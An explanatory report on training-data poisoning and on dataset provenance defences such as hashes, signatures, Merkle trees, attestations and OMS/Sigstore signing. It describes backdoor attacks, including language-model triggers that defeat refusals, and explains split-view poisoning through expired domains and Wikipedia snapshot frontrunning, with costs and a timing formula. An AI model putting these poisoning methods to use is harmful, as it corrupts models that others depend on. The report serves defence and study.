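# Provenance and signing for training datasets and embedding files

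## Data poisoning, hashes, signatures and provenance records

Machine-learning models learn their behaviour from data, so anyone who can change the data can change the model. Software has long had a similar problem, because an attacker can tamper with a program anywhere between the people who write it and the people who run it. Software publishers respond with cryptographic signatures, signed records of how they made each file, and lists of sources known to be bad. Dataset publishers can use the same tools, but it is less clear how much protection they get, because harmful training data may be exactly what its publisher released rather than a tampered copy.

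### The path of a dataset

A collection of labelled street photographs for training a model to read road signs might include one from a hobbyist's web page. The hobbyist can replace that photograph at any time, and so can anyone who breaks into the site or buys its address after the registration lapses. The page is an *upstream source*, meaning any website, dataset, model or contributor from which a dataset takes material. Cesarano and Monperrus (2026) point out in *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* that such sources can change without notice and without any change to version numbers in the systems that rely on them.

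A crawler, a program that fetches web pages automatically, then copies the photograph or notes its address. Its operators choose which pages it visits and what it does when a page fails to load, and a small change to those settings can alter the dataset even if the sources stay the same. Outsiders can also exploit the timing of collection. Wikipedia takes snapshots of its articles twice a month at known times, so a vandal can edit an article just before a snapshot, leaving other editors no time to undo the change before it is copied. In joint guidance, six security agencies from four countries cite an estimate that attackers could poison as much as 6.5% of Wikipedia this way (NSA, CISA and partner agencies, 2025).

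Software next filters out duplicates and broken files, and whoever maintains that software decides what gets through. Human annotators label the pictures "stop" or "speed limit", and a dishonest one can mislabel them. Language model training has similar steps: instruction tuning, which uses example requests and answers, and reinforcement learning from human feedback, which uses people's judgements of a model's answers. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, says both can be poisoned, since developers may recruit large numbers of people to supply the material.

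The publisher then uploads the dataset to a hosting site, where someone who has stolen the publisher's password could replace the files. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026) notes that large datasets are sometimes split across many servers. Users then have to trust every host. Some publishers release only a list of links, and each user downloads the pictures from the original pages. Anyone who buys a lapsed web address on the list then has another chance to replace the pictures, after publication. The agencies estimate that buying enough addresses for an effective attack would cost roughly $1,000 in many instances, and $60 for one image collection, COYO-700M. After the download, the files sit in the user's own storage until training begins, and insiders or intruders could alter them there.

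### Poisoning and backdoors

*Data poisoning* means adding or altering training data so that a model trained on it behaves as the attacker wants. Spam filters were an early target. In one attack that NIST describes, the attacker sends spam padded with long runs of words from legitimate email. The filter trains on these messages and learns to treat the ordinary words as signs of spam, so it blocks legitimate email. Every label in this example is correct, because the messages really were spam. *SAGE* (2026), a paper on cleaning poisoned datasets, distinguishes label-flipping attacks, which change the labels, from clean-label attacks, which alter the examples and leave the labels alone. Inspections that would immediately expose a flipped label miss clean-label poison.

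NIST considers poisoning hard to mount in the real world, because the attacker needs some control over training, but it lists a few incidents. Microsoft took down its Twitter chatbot Tay in 2016 after less than 24 hours of contact with users. Attackers sent millions of emails to skew Gmail's spam filter. Someone fed near-identical samples of one ransomware family to the malware-scanning service VirusTotal until it misclassified that family. These systems all kept learning from data that strangers sent them, and training on web data gives strangers a similar opportunity before the model exists.

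A *backdoor* is hidden behaviour, learned from poisoned data, that appears only when a chosen trigger is present. In the classic example, *BadNets* (2017), Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg put a small mark, such as a yellow square the size of a Post-it note, on images of stop signs, labelled those images as speed-limit signs and added them to the training set. The resulting networks lost less than 1% accuracy on ordinary images but classified more than 90% of marked stop signs as speed-limit signs.

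The attacker in this set-up must meet two conditions. The backdoored network must reach at least the accuracy *a*\* that the user requires on a private set of test images. And for every input *x* that carries the trigger, the network must output *l*(*x*), a wrong answer chosen by the attacker. The user's test images carry no trigger, so testing on them cannot show whether the second condition is met. The backdoor can also damage later models trained from the network. When Gu and colleagues retrained a backdoored US network to recognise Swedish signs, its accuracy fell by 25% on average when the trigger was present.

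Their attacker ran the whole training process and so had more power than someone who can only edit data. Still, their backdoors came mainly from poisoned examples, and NIST cites later work in which poisoning a relatively small portion of the dataset was enough. One set of experiments with language models needed only 250 poisoned documents. In a language model, the trigger can be a word or phrase that makes the model give answers it would otherwise refuse to give.

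Poisoned data is hard to detect. Ordinary accuracy tests reveal an attack that degrades a model's overall performance, but not one aimed at a few inputs, and methods that look for odd training examples work worst when there are few of them. NIST also reports a theoretical result that, without some assumption about the attack, a backdoor is indistinguishable from features that occur naturally in the data. For example, a network learns to associate stickers with speed-limit labels in the same way that it learns to associate red octagons with stop labels.

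### Digests, signatures and manifests

Detecting a change to a file is much easier. A *digest* is the short, fixed-length output of a cryptographic hash function. The widely used SHA-256 turns an input of any size into a 32-byte digest, and changing any bit of the input changes the digest. The publisher posts the file's digest, and the downloader computes the digest of the received file and compares the two. Both NIST and the six agencies recommend this check for data that users fetch from the web.

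If the posted digest sits on the same server as the file, an intruder can replace both, and the check will still pass. A *digital signature* guards against this. The signer uses a private key to compute a value from the digest, and anyone with the matching public key can confirm who signed the file and that it is unchanged. The user still has to obtain the right public key, and the signer has to keep the private key secret. The agencies advise publishers to sign the original version of a dataset and anyone who later revises it to sign the revision.

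A dataset may contain millions of files. A *manifest* lists each file or record in an artifact with its digest, so one signature on the manifest covers them all and lets a verifier detect a missing or extra file.

These checks only help once someone has fixed a reference copy to compare against. The agencies observe that data taken straight from a web crawl has no original curated version to attach a digest to. A page changed the day before the crawl looks the same as one unchanged for ten years.

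### Merkle trees and transparency logs

For a billion records, the 32-byte digests in a plain manifest take up 32 gigabytes, which is a lot to download in order to check one photograph. A *Merkle tree* avoids this. It is a tree of digests whose single root commits to every record and allows a user to check one record alone. The construction, with H for the hash function and ‖ for joining two strings of bytes, is:

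- leaf = H(0x00 ‖ record)
- inner node = H(0x01 ‖ left child ‖ right child)

The different opening bytes prevent an attacker from presenting an inner node as if it were a record.

*Certificate Transparency Version 2.0* (Laurie, Messeri and Stradling), a specification for public logs of website certificates, includes an example of a tree with seven records, d0 to d6. To prove that d3 is in the tree, the prover supplies three digests: *c*, the leaf for d2; *g*, the node above d0 and d1; and *l*, the node above d4, d5 and d6. The checker hashes d3, combines the result with *c* and hashes again, does the same with *g* and then with *l*, and compares the final hash with the signed root. If someone has altered d3, the final hash will not match the root.

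Each added layer doubles the number of records the tree can hold, so proving that one record belongs to a set of *n* takes at most log₂ *n* digests, rounded up. Thirty layers can hold 2³⁰ records, or about 1.07 billion. A proof for a set of a billion records therefore takes about 30 digests of 32 bytes each, or 960 bytes in all.

A *transparency log*, a public append-only record of signatures in which outsiders can detect later alteration, uses the same structure. Suppose the seven-record tree is a log, and an observer saved its root *k* when it held only four entries. To show that those four are still in place, the log's operator supplies the single digest *l*. The observer hashes *k* and *l* together and checks that the result matches the current root.

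A thief with a stolen key can still sign a poisoned dataset when signatures are logged. But if users reject signatures that are missing from the log, the thief has to record the signature publicly, where the real publisher can notice it if they are watching. A dishonest log operator can also show different versions of the log to different people, so Laurie and colleagues say that users must treat each log as a trusted third party. Birkholz, Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues (2026), in *An Architecture for Trustworthy and Transparent Digital Supply Chains*, extend the idea from certificates to signed statements about any product. They claim only that it provides accountability, since a dishonest signer can still register a false statement.

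### Attestations

A bare signature on a file does not carry its own meaning. It might identify the maker, or it might mark the file as fit for some purpose, and signer and user have to settle which by other means. SLSA's *Software attestations* sets out a fuller alternative. SLSA, short for Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts, is an industry specification of graded requirements for trustworthy build and source records. An *attestation* is a signed, machine-readable statement about an artifact, such as how someone built it. For the street photographs it might look like this:

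| Part | Example |
|---|---|
| Subject | street-photos-v2, with its SHA-256 digest |
| Type of claim | Provenance |
| Claim | The publisher's build server made these files on 3 March from two named collections, using version 1.4 of the filter |
| Signature | Made with the build server's private key |

*Provenance* here means a record of where an artifact came from and what happened to it. The *builder* is the platform that runs the process and signs the record, in this case the build server.

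SLSA recommends an attestation format from in-toto, a project for signing the steps of a software supply chain. Under in-toto's *Statement layer specification*, an attestation applies to a file based only on its digest, so it still applies if the dataset is renamed but not if a single pixel is edited. A subject may list digests from several hash functions, and a match on any one of them counts. Accepting a weak function would therefore weaken the whole check, so producer and user have to agree beforehand on which functions are acceptable.

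### Deny-lists and allow-lists

Users also need a rule for which sources, files or records to admit. A *deny-list* blocks the ones it names and admits everything else, including sources nobody has checked. An attacker can therefore get past a deny-list of websites by registering a new address, or past a deny-list of file digests by changing one pixel in an image. An *allow-list* admits only what it names, which prevents both attacks but excludes most of the web. It can still admit poisoned data if a trusted address changes hands.

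The six agencies advise organisations to use only authoritative sources as far as possible, which leans towards allow-lists. For crawled data, they consider judgements about which domains to trust to be ad hoc and insufficient, and suggest checking for agreement between sites instead. For example, a developer might accept an image and caption only if the pair appears on many websites, so that an attacker would have to control many of them.

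### Embeddings

An *embedding* is a list of numbers that represents a text, image or concept for a model, usually with similar numbers for similar things. An embedding file stores one or more of these lists. Some files hold an embedding for each word in a vocabulary, and others hold embeddings computed from a dataset's images or texts. Vector indexes let a running system search documents by meaning and pass the relevant ones to a language model. Some small files add a single new concept, such as a particular face or drawing style, to an image generator.

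Nobody can inspect an embedding by eye, the way a person can spot a sticker on a stop sign in a photograph. An embedding's numbers also depend on the model that produced them. Cesarano and Monperrus describe an operator who updates the embedding model but keeps the old index. The system keeps running with no obvious error, even though the index no longer fits the model. Every digest would still match, so a useful provenance record for an embedding file has to identify the model as well as the source material.

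### Three separate claims

Someone deciding whether to trust a dataset needs to assess whether the data has changed since publication, whether its recorded history is accurate, and whether its content is harmless. Suppose an attacker put the stickered stop signs online, with false captions, before the crawler arrived. The publisher collects them in good faith, the builder records each step accurately, and the publisher signs the result. Every signature is valid and the history is accurate, but a model trained on the data may still learn the backdoor.

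Digests and signatures show whether a file has changed since publication, as long as the signing keys are safe. Checking that a provenance record is true is harder, because the evidence comes from the party that signed it. Cesarano and Monperrus argue that SLSA and in-toto move trust from the artifact to the attestor, so an attacker who controls the signing platform can issue valid provenance for a poisoned training run. Provenance is easier to check for data than for models. Two training runs give different weights even with the same procedure, but many data-processing steps are deterministic, so an outsider who has the inputs and the program can repeat such a step and compare digests.

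No equivalent test can show that a dataset is harmless. The agencies want curators to certify, to the best of their ability, that a dataset contained no malicious material when they published it, but the same guidance calls filtering at web scale "a best-effort endeavor". A signature on that certificate shows who made the judgement but doesn't make the judgement more reliable. Birkholz and colleagues note that a signature may still verify after people have found the signed information unreliable.

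A dataset can also fail a hash check or have a false provenance record without being poisoned. A disk error that garbles one photograph changes the digest but doesn't make the dataset dangerous. A publisher who lies about where the pictures came from, perhaps to hide a copyright problem, may still be distributing clean data.

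## LAION-400M: image datasets published as lists of web links

LAION-400M is a dataset for training image models, released in 2021 by the German non-profit research organisation LAION. It lists the web addresses of 408 million pictures, with a caption for each. The pictures stay on the websites where LAION's crawler found them, and anyone who wants to train on the dataset has to download them from there.

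*Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) showed that an outsider could use this arrangement to change what other people train on, without breaking into any computer. Hundreds of earlier papers had assumed an attacker could already alter the training set, and studied how much damage would follow or how to prevent it. Carlini and colleagues investigated whether an attacker could get poisoned data into a real dataset, and how much that would cost. The $60 and 6.5% of Wikipedia figures in the six agencies' guidance come from their work.

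### Why publishers release links

Publishers release links instead of pictures partly because the pictures take up far more space. The research project DataComp published CommonPool, a list of 12.8 billion captioned pictures, and estimates that the list takes up 3 terabytes and the downloaded pictures 450 terabytes. Copyright is another reason, because a publisher that hosted the pictures would be distributing other people's work. LAION says in *Questions, answered* that it hosts no images and that research exemptions in EU and German law cover its use of copyrighted material. Links also help a little with privacy, because later users can't download a photograph that its owner has deleted.

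The publisher's crawler downloads a picture from each address, but the publisher releases only the address and a caption. A user who visits the same address months or years later may receive a different picture. Even if the publisher signs the list, verifying the signature won't reveal the change, because the signature covers only the addresses and captions.

### Buying expired domains

Carlini and colleagues call the attack on this gap *split-view poisoning*. Website owners lease their domain names, usually for a year at a time, and whoever takes over a lapsed lease controls what every address on that domain returns. Criminals had already bought the lapsed domains of defunct banks, and domains from which other sites loaded program code. A dataset poisoner can do the same, using the published list to find which addresses to fill, and then wait without knowing who will download the dataset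 or when. The attacker can't change the captions or add links, but the substituted images escape the publisher's filtering because the publisher filtered the originals.

The study covered ten datasets: three older collections of celebrity faces and seven sets of captioned pictures released between 2018 and 2022. The researchers looked up every domain from two data centres, in May and August 2022, and counted a domain as expired only if all four lookups reported that the name did not exist. They then checked which expired names a registrar was selling, leaving out names held by speculators. They ranked these names by pictures per dollar and calculated how many pictures a given budget would cover. The table gives their percentages for five of the datasets, with the last column converted into a count.

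| Dataset | Pictures listed | On expired domains | Purchasable for $1,000 | As a count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAION-400M | 408 million | 0.71% | at least 0.05% | about 204,000 |
| COYO-700M | 747 million | 1.51% | at least 0.10% | about 747,000 |
| LAION-2B-en | 2.3 billion | 0.29% | at least 0.01% | about 232,000 |
| Conceptual 12M | 12 million | 1.19% | at least 0.12% | about 14,000 |
| FaceScrub | 100,000 | 4.51% | at least 0.61% | about 610 |

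A budget of $60 a year was enough to control at least 0.01% of the images in each dataset, or about 40,800 images in LAION-400M and 74,700 in COYO-700M.

Older lists tend to have more dead domains, but new lists are also vulnerable. COYO-700M was released during the study, and on that day an attacker could already have bought lapsed domains hosting 0.1% of its pictures for under $1,000. Collecting the dataset had taken nearly a year, long enough for some of the first domains visited to lapse.

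### Measuring who still downloads the lists

Buying a domain in 2022 doesn't affect people who downloaded the pictures in 2021, so the threat depends on how many people still download them. To measure this, Carlini and colleagues bought six expired domains for each dataset, the three with the most pictures and three at random, and logged requests for twelve months. They returned only the standard "not found" error.

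About 15 million requests came in each month, many of them from search engines and other crawlers that were not downloading the datasets. The researchers counted a visitor as downloading a dataset only if it requested at least 90% of the dataset's pictures on the purchased domains, including at least one from each of the six, and if at least half of its requests to those domains were for pictures on the list. For CC3M, a list of 3.3 million pictures, 64 of the 2,401 IP addresses that visited each month met both conditions. The lists are in random order, and these remaining visitors requested pictures from top to bottom, which supports the interpretation that they were downloading the dataset.

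LAION-400M had at least ten such downloads a month. Over six months the researchers counted more than 800 across the ten datasets, all of which they could have poisoned. The true number may be higher, because the method misses anyone who spread a download over several internet addresses. It also misses indirect users. People rarely download the largest lists in full, but other researchers extract smaller datasets from them, and links to the purchased domains would carry over.

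### What the substituted pictures could do

Spending $60 to control 0.01% of a dataset is useful to an attacker only if so small a share can change a model. Carlini and colleagues tested this on their own copy of LAION-400M with an OpenCLIP model, which learns to match pictures with text. An attacker can't write the captions, so the researchers looked for links that already had useful ones. For example, to make the model associate an unrelated photograph with apples, they found 1,000 pictures that had "apple" in their captions and were hosted on purchasable domains. They replaced all of these with the photograph, so it appeared in training 1,000 times, each time with a caption mentioning apples.

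They tried this with ten labels in one training run, and it worked for six of them. In the same run they paired ten harmless pictures with captions that LAION's own data marked as unsafe, so that a safety filter built on the model would block the pictures. That worked about 90% of the time. Each target took 1,000 pictures, or 0.00025% of the dataset, and the domains needed for all ten labels together cost at most $1,000.

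The 40,800 pictures that $60 buys are forty times as many as one target needed, though pictures on the cheapest domains may not have the right captions. The experiment changed the model's answer for particular photographs chosen in advance. The researchers did not test a backdoor trigger, which would work on any picture.

They also looked for signs that someone had already carried out the attack, by searching for domains that had changed hands since a dataset's release and now returned different pictures. In CC3M they found one such domain, owned by a speculator whose server answered every request with an advertisement. In LAION-400M they inspected a few thousand domains, including the 700 with the most altered pictures, and none looked malicious. This is some evidence that nobody had carried out the attack by August 2022, but the LAION-400M search covered only a small sample of its 5.6 million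 domains.

### Editing Wikipedia just before a snapshot

Wikipedia forbids crawlers from scraping the live site but offers complete snapshots. Everyone who downloads a given snapshot gets the same text, so, as the agencies warn, an attacker has to make a malicious edit just before Wikipedia copies the page. The edit stays in that snapshot permanently, even if an editor removes it from the live page a minute later. Carlini and colleagues call this *frontrunning poisoning*. The snapshots matter because English Wikipedia supplied over 75% of the words used to train BERT, an influential early language model.

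Copying English Wikipedia takes nearly a day, and the attacker needs to know when the process will reach a particular article. At the time of the study, several programs worked through the articles in order of their ID numbers, at a steady speed, and Wikimedia, the foundation behind Wikipedia, published the starting time live. If *t*₀ is the start of the snapshot and *t*ᵢ the moment it reaches article *i*, then

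*t*ᵢ ≈ *t*₀ + (*t*ᵢ,prev − *t*₀,prev)

where "prev" marks the same times in the previous snapshot. An article that the last snapshot reached seven hours after it began will come up about seven hours into the next one. Wikipedia doesn't publish *t*ᵢ,prev, but the edit history shows which edits got into the last snapshot and which came too late. Because the programs copy articles in order, edits to neighbouring articles narrow the interval further. Most of the resulting predictions were right to within about 30 minutes.

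The researchers next estimated how long a bad edit survives. They searched 18 months of existing edit history for edits whose comments described them as reversions, and measured how long each had taken. About 32% came more than an hour after the edit they undid.

An attacker who edits too early risks a reversion before the copy, and one who edits too late misses the copy. If *a* is the adjustment the attacker makes to the predicted time, the share of edits that end up in the snapshot is at least

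*A*(*a*) = average over all articles of (1 − *r*ᵢ) × *e*ᵢ

Here *r*ᵢ is the probability that an editor reverts the change before the latest possible time of the copy, and *e*ᵢ is 1 if the edit came before the earliest possible time and 0 otherwise. The best choice of *a* gives 0.065, the 6.5% the agencies cite. This figure is much lower than 32% because the formula assumes the worst case for the attacker at both ends of the interval.

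The 6.5% figure is more useful as the minimum chance that a single well-timed edit succeeds. An attacker is unlikely to poison that share of Wikipedia, since the site would block an account or internet address that edited so many articles, but one interested in a few articles could try again with every snapshot. Of 35 editions in other languages, 22 were easier to poison than the English one. The estimates ranged from 0.95% to 25.3%, with a median of 8.2%. Smaller editions take less time to copy, which makes the timing easier to predict.

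Carlini and colleagues proposed two remedies. Wikipedia could copy articles in random order over 24 hours, so an attacker would have to keep an edit in place without knowing when the article would be copied. Given an average review time of 2.5 hours, they estimate that this would protect 1 − 2.5/24, or about 89.5%, of articles. Alternatively, Wikipedia could make the copy, hold it for a day, and apply any reversions trusted moderators make in the meantime. Half of all reversions come within five minutes and 90% within a day, so the wait would cut the surviving vandalism from 50% to 10%.

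Both remedies depend on someone noticing the edit. Attackers could choose articles that get little attention or languages with few moderators, and could use new accounts to restore an edit after it is removed. A change that looks reasonable to a human reader would get through however long the delay. Researchers at Wikimedia acknowledged the vulnerability before the paper appeared.

### A digest for every picture

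The remedy for lists of links is simpler. The publisher adds each picture's SHA-256 digest to its row, and the user's software discards any download that doesn't match. Someone who later buys the domain that hosts a picture cannot practically make a different picture with the same digest, so the check stops split-view poisoning completely, as long as the list itself is genuine.

Checking digests also discards many good pictures. Websites resize images, crop them, save them in new formats or replace them with sharper versions, and each of these changes the digest. Carlini and colleagues compared the original CC3M files from 2018 with a fresh download from 2023. Of 3.3 million pictures, 2.9 million were still online, but only 1.1 million matched. A user who insisted on matching digests would lose 62% of the pictures still available and keep a third of the original dataset. Almost all of that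 loss seems unnecessary, because the search for real attacks on CC3M found only a speculator's advertisements.

A *perceptual hash* is a short code that stays the same, or nearly so, when a picture changes slightly, so it can still match a picture that has been resized. COYO-700M includes one for each image. But perceptual hashes are less secure than cryptographic ones, because an attacker can adjust a poisoned picture until its hash matches that of the original.

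Digests also don't protect against an image that was already bad when the crawler first downloaded it, as in the earlier example of the stickered stop signs. This could happen during a year of collection like COYO-700M's, because a domain can change hands after the crawler extracts a link and before it downloads the image.

Publishers who add digests to an old dataset need the original files, because digests computed from a new download would match any files that had been substituted by then. When Carlini and colleagues examined LAION-400M, the raw files from the original crawl had not survived. They had to compare pictures using stored embeddings, which can show that a picture has changed but can't supply its original digest.

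The user still has to trust the publisher's list. Carlini and colleagues suggest recording each link, caption and digest in a transparency log, so that a compromised publisher could not secretly give different lists to different people. Users who already have the images can use dataset-management tools such as DVC and lakeFS, which Cesarano and Monperrus describe. These tools save a permanent reference to one state of a dataset, so that later training runs use the same files, but the saved version will include any poisoned images from the first download.

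### Who adopted digests

Before the study, only two of the ten datasets, PubFig and FaceScrub, came with cryptographic digests of the pictures. The researchers examined the six most popular download scripts for each and found only one per dataset that could check the digests, so few people benefited. LAION had published digests for its later and larger LAION-5B, but they covered the text of the address and caption, not the picture.

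After Carlini and colleagues contacted the maintainers, six datasets added SHA-256 digests of their images: CC3M, Conceptual 12M, LAION-400M and the three parts of LAION-5B. Three large datasets that appeared after the paper's first release, including the web data for the Falcon language models, had no digests.

The researchers also added a checking option to img2dataset, the program behind about three quarters of the requests to their domains. The program computes and stores a SHA-256 digest for each picture, but compares it with the published one only if the user turns the option on. Its documentation offers the check to those who "want to be extra safe" and warns that some of the rejected images are still good. The example command there uses MD5, an older hash function for which an attacker can construct two files with the same digest. Someone who controlled a page before the crawl could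 prepare a harmless picture and a poisoned one with the same digest, then swap them later.

Reviewers for the 2024 IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy accepted the paper but complained that the attack works only where standard integrity checks are absent, and so reveals no flaw in established security methods. Carlini and colleagues replied that this was true of every large dataset of the past decade. They added that LAION-400M's makers had kept the check optional because many people would rather have an accurate model than a secure one. The reviewers have a point about the cryptography, which was decades old. But people may not use a known solution if it means discarding most of the available data.

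### Link datasets in 2025 and 2026

Researchers still publish and download datasets in this form. Hong, Hutson and colleagues (2025), in *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems*, report 2.2 million downloads of the DataComp datasets, half a million of them in October 2024. Those are downloads of the lists and their subsets, so they aren't comparable with the downloads of complete image sets that Carlini and colleagues counted. CommonPool's list includes a hash for each image, but each user has to run a crawler to get the images.

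The links keep decaying. *How Do Data Owners Say No?* (2025), a study of consent in web-scraped data, found that 9.8 million of the 12.8 million pictures in CommonPool's smallest version were still accessible, and warns that re-downloading exposes users to poisoning. For *A Matched-Budget Audit Framework for Recaptioned Image-Text Supervision Distributions* (2026), Oh, Park and colleagues were still crawling DataComp's links in April 2026. Of the 371.8 million addresses they had tried, 76.1% returned a file and 10.9 million (2.9%) failed because the domain name could not be found. Some of those failures may have been temporary, and nobody checked how many of the names were for sale, so the 2.9% isn't directly comparable with the 0.71% for LAION-400M. They then released new captions for about 490 million pictures, again without the pictures, though their record format has fields for the source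 address and a SHA-256 digest.

Checks on downloaded files are often meant to catch failed downloads rather than tampering. *Theia* (2026) describes software for rebuilding part of Incidents1M, a collection of disaster and accident images whose makers distribute only links because of copyright and bandwidth. The software checks that each file has downloaded completely and replaces dead links with others from the list until it has 100,000 images. This keeps out broken files and error pages, but it would not catch a poisoned image that downloaded completely.

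LAION has also kept the link format. It withdrew LAION-5B in December 2023 over illegal images, and LAION (2024) announced a cleaned replacement the following August that again pairs text with links. LAION also offers a revised version of LAION-400M on the hosting site Hugging Face, where its page lists 2,577 downloads in one month.

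## OpenSSF Model Signing: putting a signature on dataset files

Many publishers upload a dataset's files to a host such as Hugging Face or Kaggle instead of releasing a list of links. This avoids the problem of expired domains, but users must trust the host to deliver the files the publisher uploaded. OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) is a standard format for signing a whole set of files so users can check them without relying on the host. The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group, released it in June 2025.

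OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) was designed for models, but it works on files of any kind. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) lists datasets among the things a single signature can cover. The signature can also cover an embedding file, but signing the individual vectors inside it requires a different format, VectorPin.

### From files to a signed manifest

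Suppose the publisher of the street photographs keeps them in a folder of 1,000 archive files, with the labels in one more file. Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* (2025) describes how the signing software would handle such a folder:

1. It computes a digest of every file, using SHA-256 or another hash function. It can also divide a large file into pieces and hash each piece.
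2. It writes a manifest that pairs each file's path with its digest.
3. It puts the manifest into an in-toto statement, the attestation format described earlier, as the list of subjects. The statement also has room for further claims, such as a description of the contents.
4. It signs the statement with the publisher's private key and wraps the statement and signature together in an "envelope".
5. If the publisher uses Sigstore, a free public signing service, it records the signature in Sigstore's transparency log and receives a proof that the entry is there.
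6. It saves the envelope, the log proof and the certificate or public key as one small file, which the publisher posts next to the data.

The user's software first checks the signature and, for Sigstore signatures, the log proof. It then hashes the downloaded files and compares the results with the signed manifest. In Red Hat's demonstration, the user signs a language model and deletes one configuration file, and the check then fails.

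Signing each file separately would be simpler, but it would let someone combine genuine files that don't belong together. If version 2 of the street photographs put the pictures in a new order, a dishonest host could pair them with the labels from version 1. Every signature would be valid, but many stop signs would have the wrong label. Signing a single archive of all the files prevents this, but correcting one label then means redistributing the whole archive. With a manifest, the publisher hashes the corrected file and signs a new list, and users download only the file that changed.

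### Long-lived keys and short-lived certificates

OMS lets publishers choose how to sign. The traditional way is to create a private key, guard it for years and give users the matching public key, often in a certificate from an authority that confirms the owner's name.

Sigstore lets people sign by logging in through Google, GitHub or Microsoft instead of keeping a long-lived key. Its certificate authority issues a certificate that links a newly made key to the login identity. According to Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML*, the certificate lasts just long enough to sign one model. The log entry records the signing time, so users can still verify the signature after the certificate expires. Automated jobs can also sign, under the job's own identity.

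| | Long-lived key or certificate | Sigstore |
|---|---|---|
| What the publisher must protect | The private key, for years | The login account or automated job |
| What the user must know | The right public key or certificate | The publisher's login identity and login service |
| Public record of each signature | None required | An entry in the transparency log |

Sigstore recommends its own service as the default for every machine-learning project, partly because any signature an employee secretly made in the company's name would appear in the service's log. The documentation for its signing tool, *model-signing 1.1.1* (2025), advises signers to watch the log for their own identity and says the software for doing so is still in development.

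Two large companies sign with ordinary certificates instead. IBM's *Granite trust, safety and security* tells users to check Granite models up to version 4.2 against a Sigstore identity, and later ones against a certificate that leads back to DigiCert, a commercial certificate authority. NVIDIA, the chipmaker, uses its own certificate. Users who already trust those certificates need no login identity, but the signatures don't come with a public log entry.

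How the user gets the certificate also matters. In NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*, users download it from the same catalogue as the model. An intruder who controlled the catalogue could replace the model, the signature and the certificate together, and only users who had kept an earlier copy of the certificate would notice. IBM has users download DigiCert's certificate from DigiCert and compare three certificate digests with those on IBM's website, so an intruder at the site hosting the models would also have to alter IBM's page.

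### What publishers sign today

NVIDIA has signed all of its own models in its NGC catalogue since March 2025, and describes itself as the first major model hub to do so. The catalogue marks them with a "Signed" badge. IBM signs its Granite language models but calls the feature experimental. OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025) describes how engineers tested a system that automatically signs each model during upload to Kaggle, Google's hosting site for models and datasets.

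These deployments all cover models. When OpenSSF launched the signing tool in April 2025, it listed dataset signatures as a next step. A talk at SciPy 2025, a conference on scientific software, presented a way to record models and datasets in a single manifest. If a dataset turned out to be poisoned, its users could then look up which models had been trained on it. As of October 2025, the tool's documentation still covered only models.

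Dataset publishers can already use the tool, because it will sign any folder. A few have signed datasets, with this tool or another. For example, Attestrum's *wikitext-103-sealed*, a copy of a well-known collection of Wikipedia text, is tagged "sigstore-signed" on Hugging Face, where Attestrum's account has one follower. Attestrum did not create the original collection, and its signature can show that the copy hasn't changed since Attestrum signed it, but not that the copy matches the original.

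Ordinary software is well ahead of datasets in adopting signing. Sigstore's *Cosign v3 is now available* lists three large software package distributors, Homebrew, PyPI and Maven Central, that adopted Sigstore-signed attestations between May 2024 and January 2025.

An OMS signature on a model covers only the files in its manifest, which rarely include the training data. Maruseac and colleagues say that OpenSSF is working with another industry group to add details such as training data sources. Until those details are added, a user can use the signature to confirm that a model is the one NVIDIA released, but not to learn anything about its training data.

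### The time it takes to hash a large dataset

To verify a dataset, the user's computer has to read and hash every byte. At 2 gigabytes a second, a 10-terabyte dataset takes 5,000 seconds, or about 83 minutes. Each step of SHA-256 needs the result of the one before, so extra processors can't speed up the hashing of a single file, but they can hash different files at once. Eight processes, each hashing 2 gigabytes a second, would finish in a little over ten minutes if the storage could supply 16 gigabytes a second.

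Even 83 minutes adds little to a training run that lasts weeks. But Gan and Ghodsi (2025) argue in *Sentry* that users should check their data every time they use it, because an insider can alter files after the first check. They cite an intern at ByteDance, TikTok's owner, who sabotaged the company's models. Frequent checks make speed more important, and they built Sentry to hash the data on the GPU, the chip that also runs the training. Some systems already send data straight from storage to the GPU, and checking it on the main processor would send it by a slower route.

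Training software shuffles the records, often mixing several datasets, while an ordinary digest depends on the order of the bytes. Sentry therefore hashes each record separately and adds up the results, a method called *lattice hashing*:

*L*(*M*₁, …, *M*ₖ) = *h*(*M*₁) + *h*(*M*₂) + … + *h*(*M*ₖ) mod 2¹⁶

Here *h*(*M*) is the 64-byte digest of one record, treated as a row of 32 numbers between 0 and 65,535. The software adds the rows position by position, and any sum above 65,535 wraps around, starting again from 0. The order of the records doesn't affect the total.

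For example, if each digest were a single number from 0 to 15, records with digests 12, 7 and 9 would add up to 28, which wraps round to 12. To remove the record with digest 7, the publisher would subtract 7 from the total to get 5, without hashing the remaining records again. With an ordinary digest of one large file, the publisher would have to hash the whole file again.

Each dataset provider signs the total of its records' hashes, and each record carries a label that identifies its provider. During training, Sentry keeps a running total for each provider. When a batch reaches the GPU, Sentry hashes each record, adds the hash to its provider's total and passes the batch on for training. After the last batch, it compares its totals with the signed ones. For pictures, it hashes the decoded pixels instead of the file, so lossless conversion to another format wouldn't cause a mismatch.

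The comparison comes only after the model has trained on all the data, so a user who finds a mismatch has to discard that pass and go back to an earlier copy of the model. Because the digests are added together, an attacker who can replace many records could also search for poisoned replacements whose digests add up to the original total. Longer digests make the search harder, but Gan and Ghodsi's evaluation measures speed and memory use and doesn't test this attack.

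The Sentry paper reports that Sentry authenticates models up to 269 times faster than standard signing on a CPU, and datasets up to 180 times faster. The 269-fold gain was for a model with 1.6 billion parameters, using the hash function SHA-3. With SHA-256, the gain was only 1.1 to 30 times on the main test machine, because modern CPUs have special instructions for that function.

For datasets, the whole process of loading, checking and preparing the records ran up to 27 times faster for CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures, and up to 10 times faster for HellaSwag, a set of short texts. Part of that gain came from moving other steps to the GPU, so the share of time spent on authentication is a better measure of how much time the check adds. With batches of 32 records, that share fell from 41% to 13% for the pictures and from 76% to 5% for the texts. Going from one data provider to 128 added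 only 15% to the authentication time.

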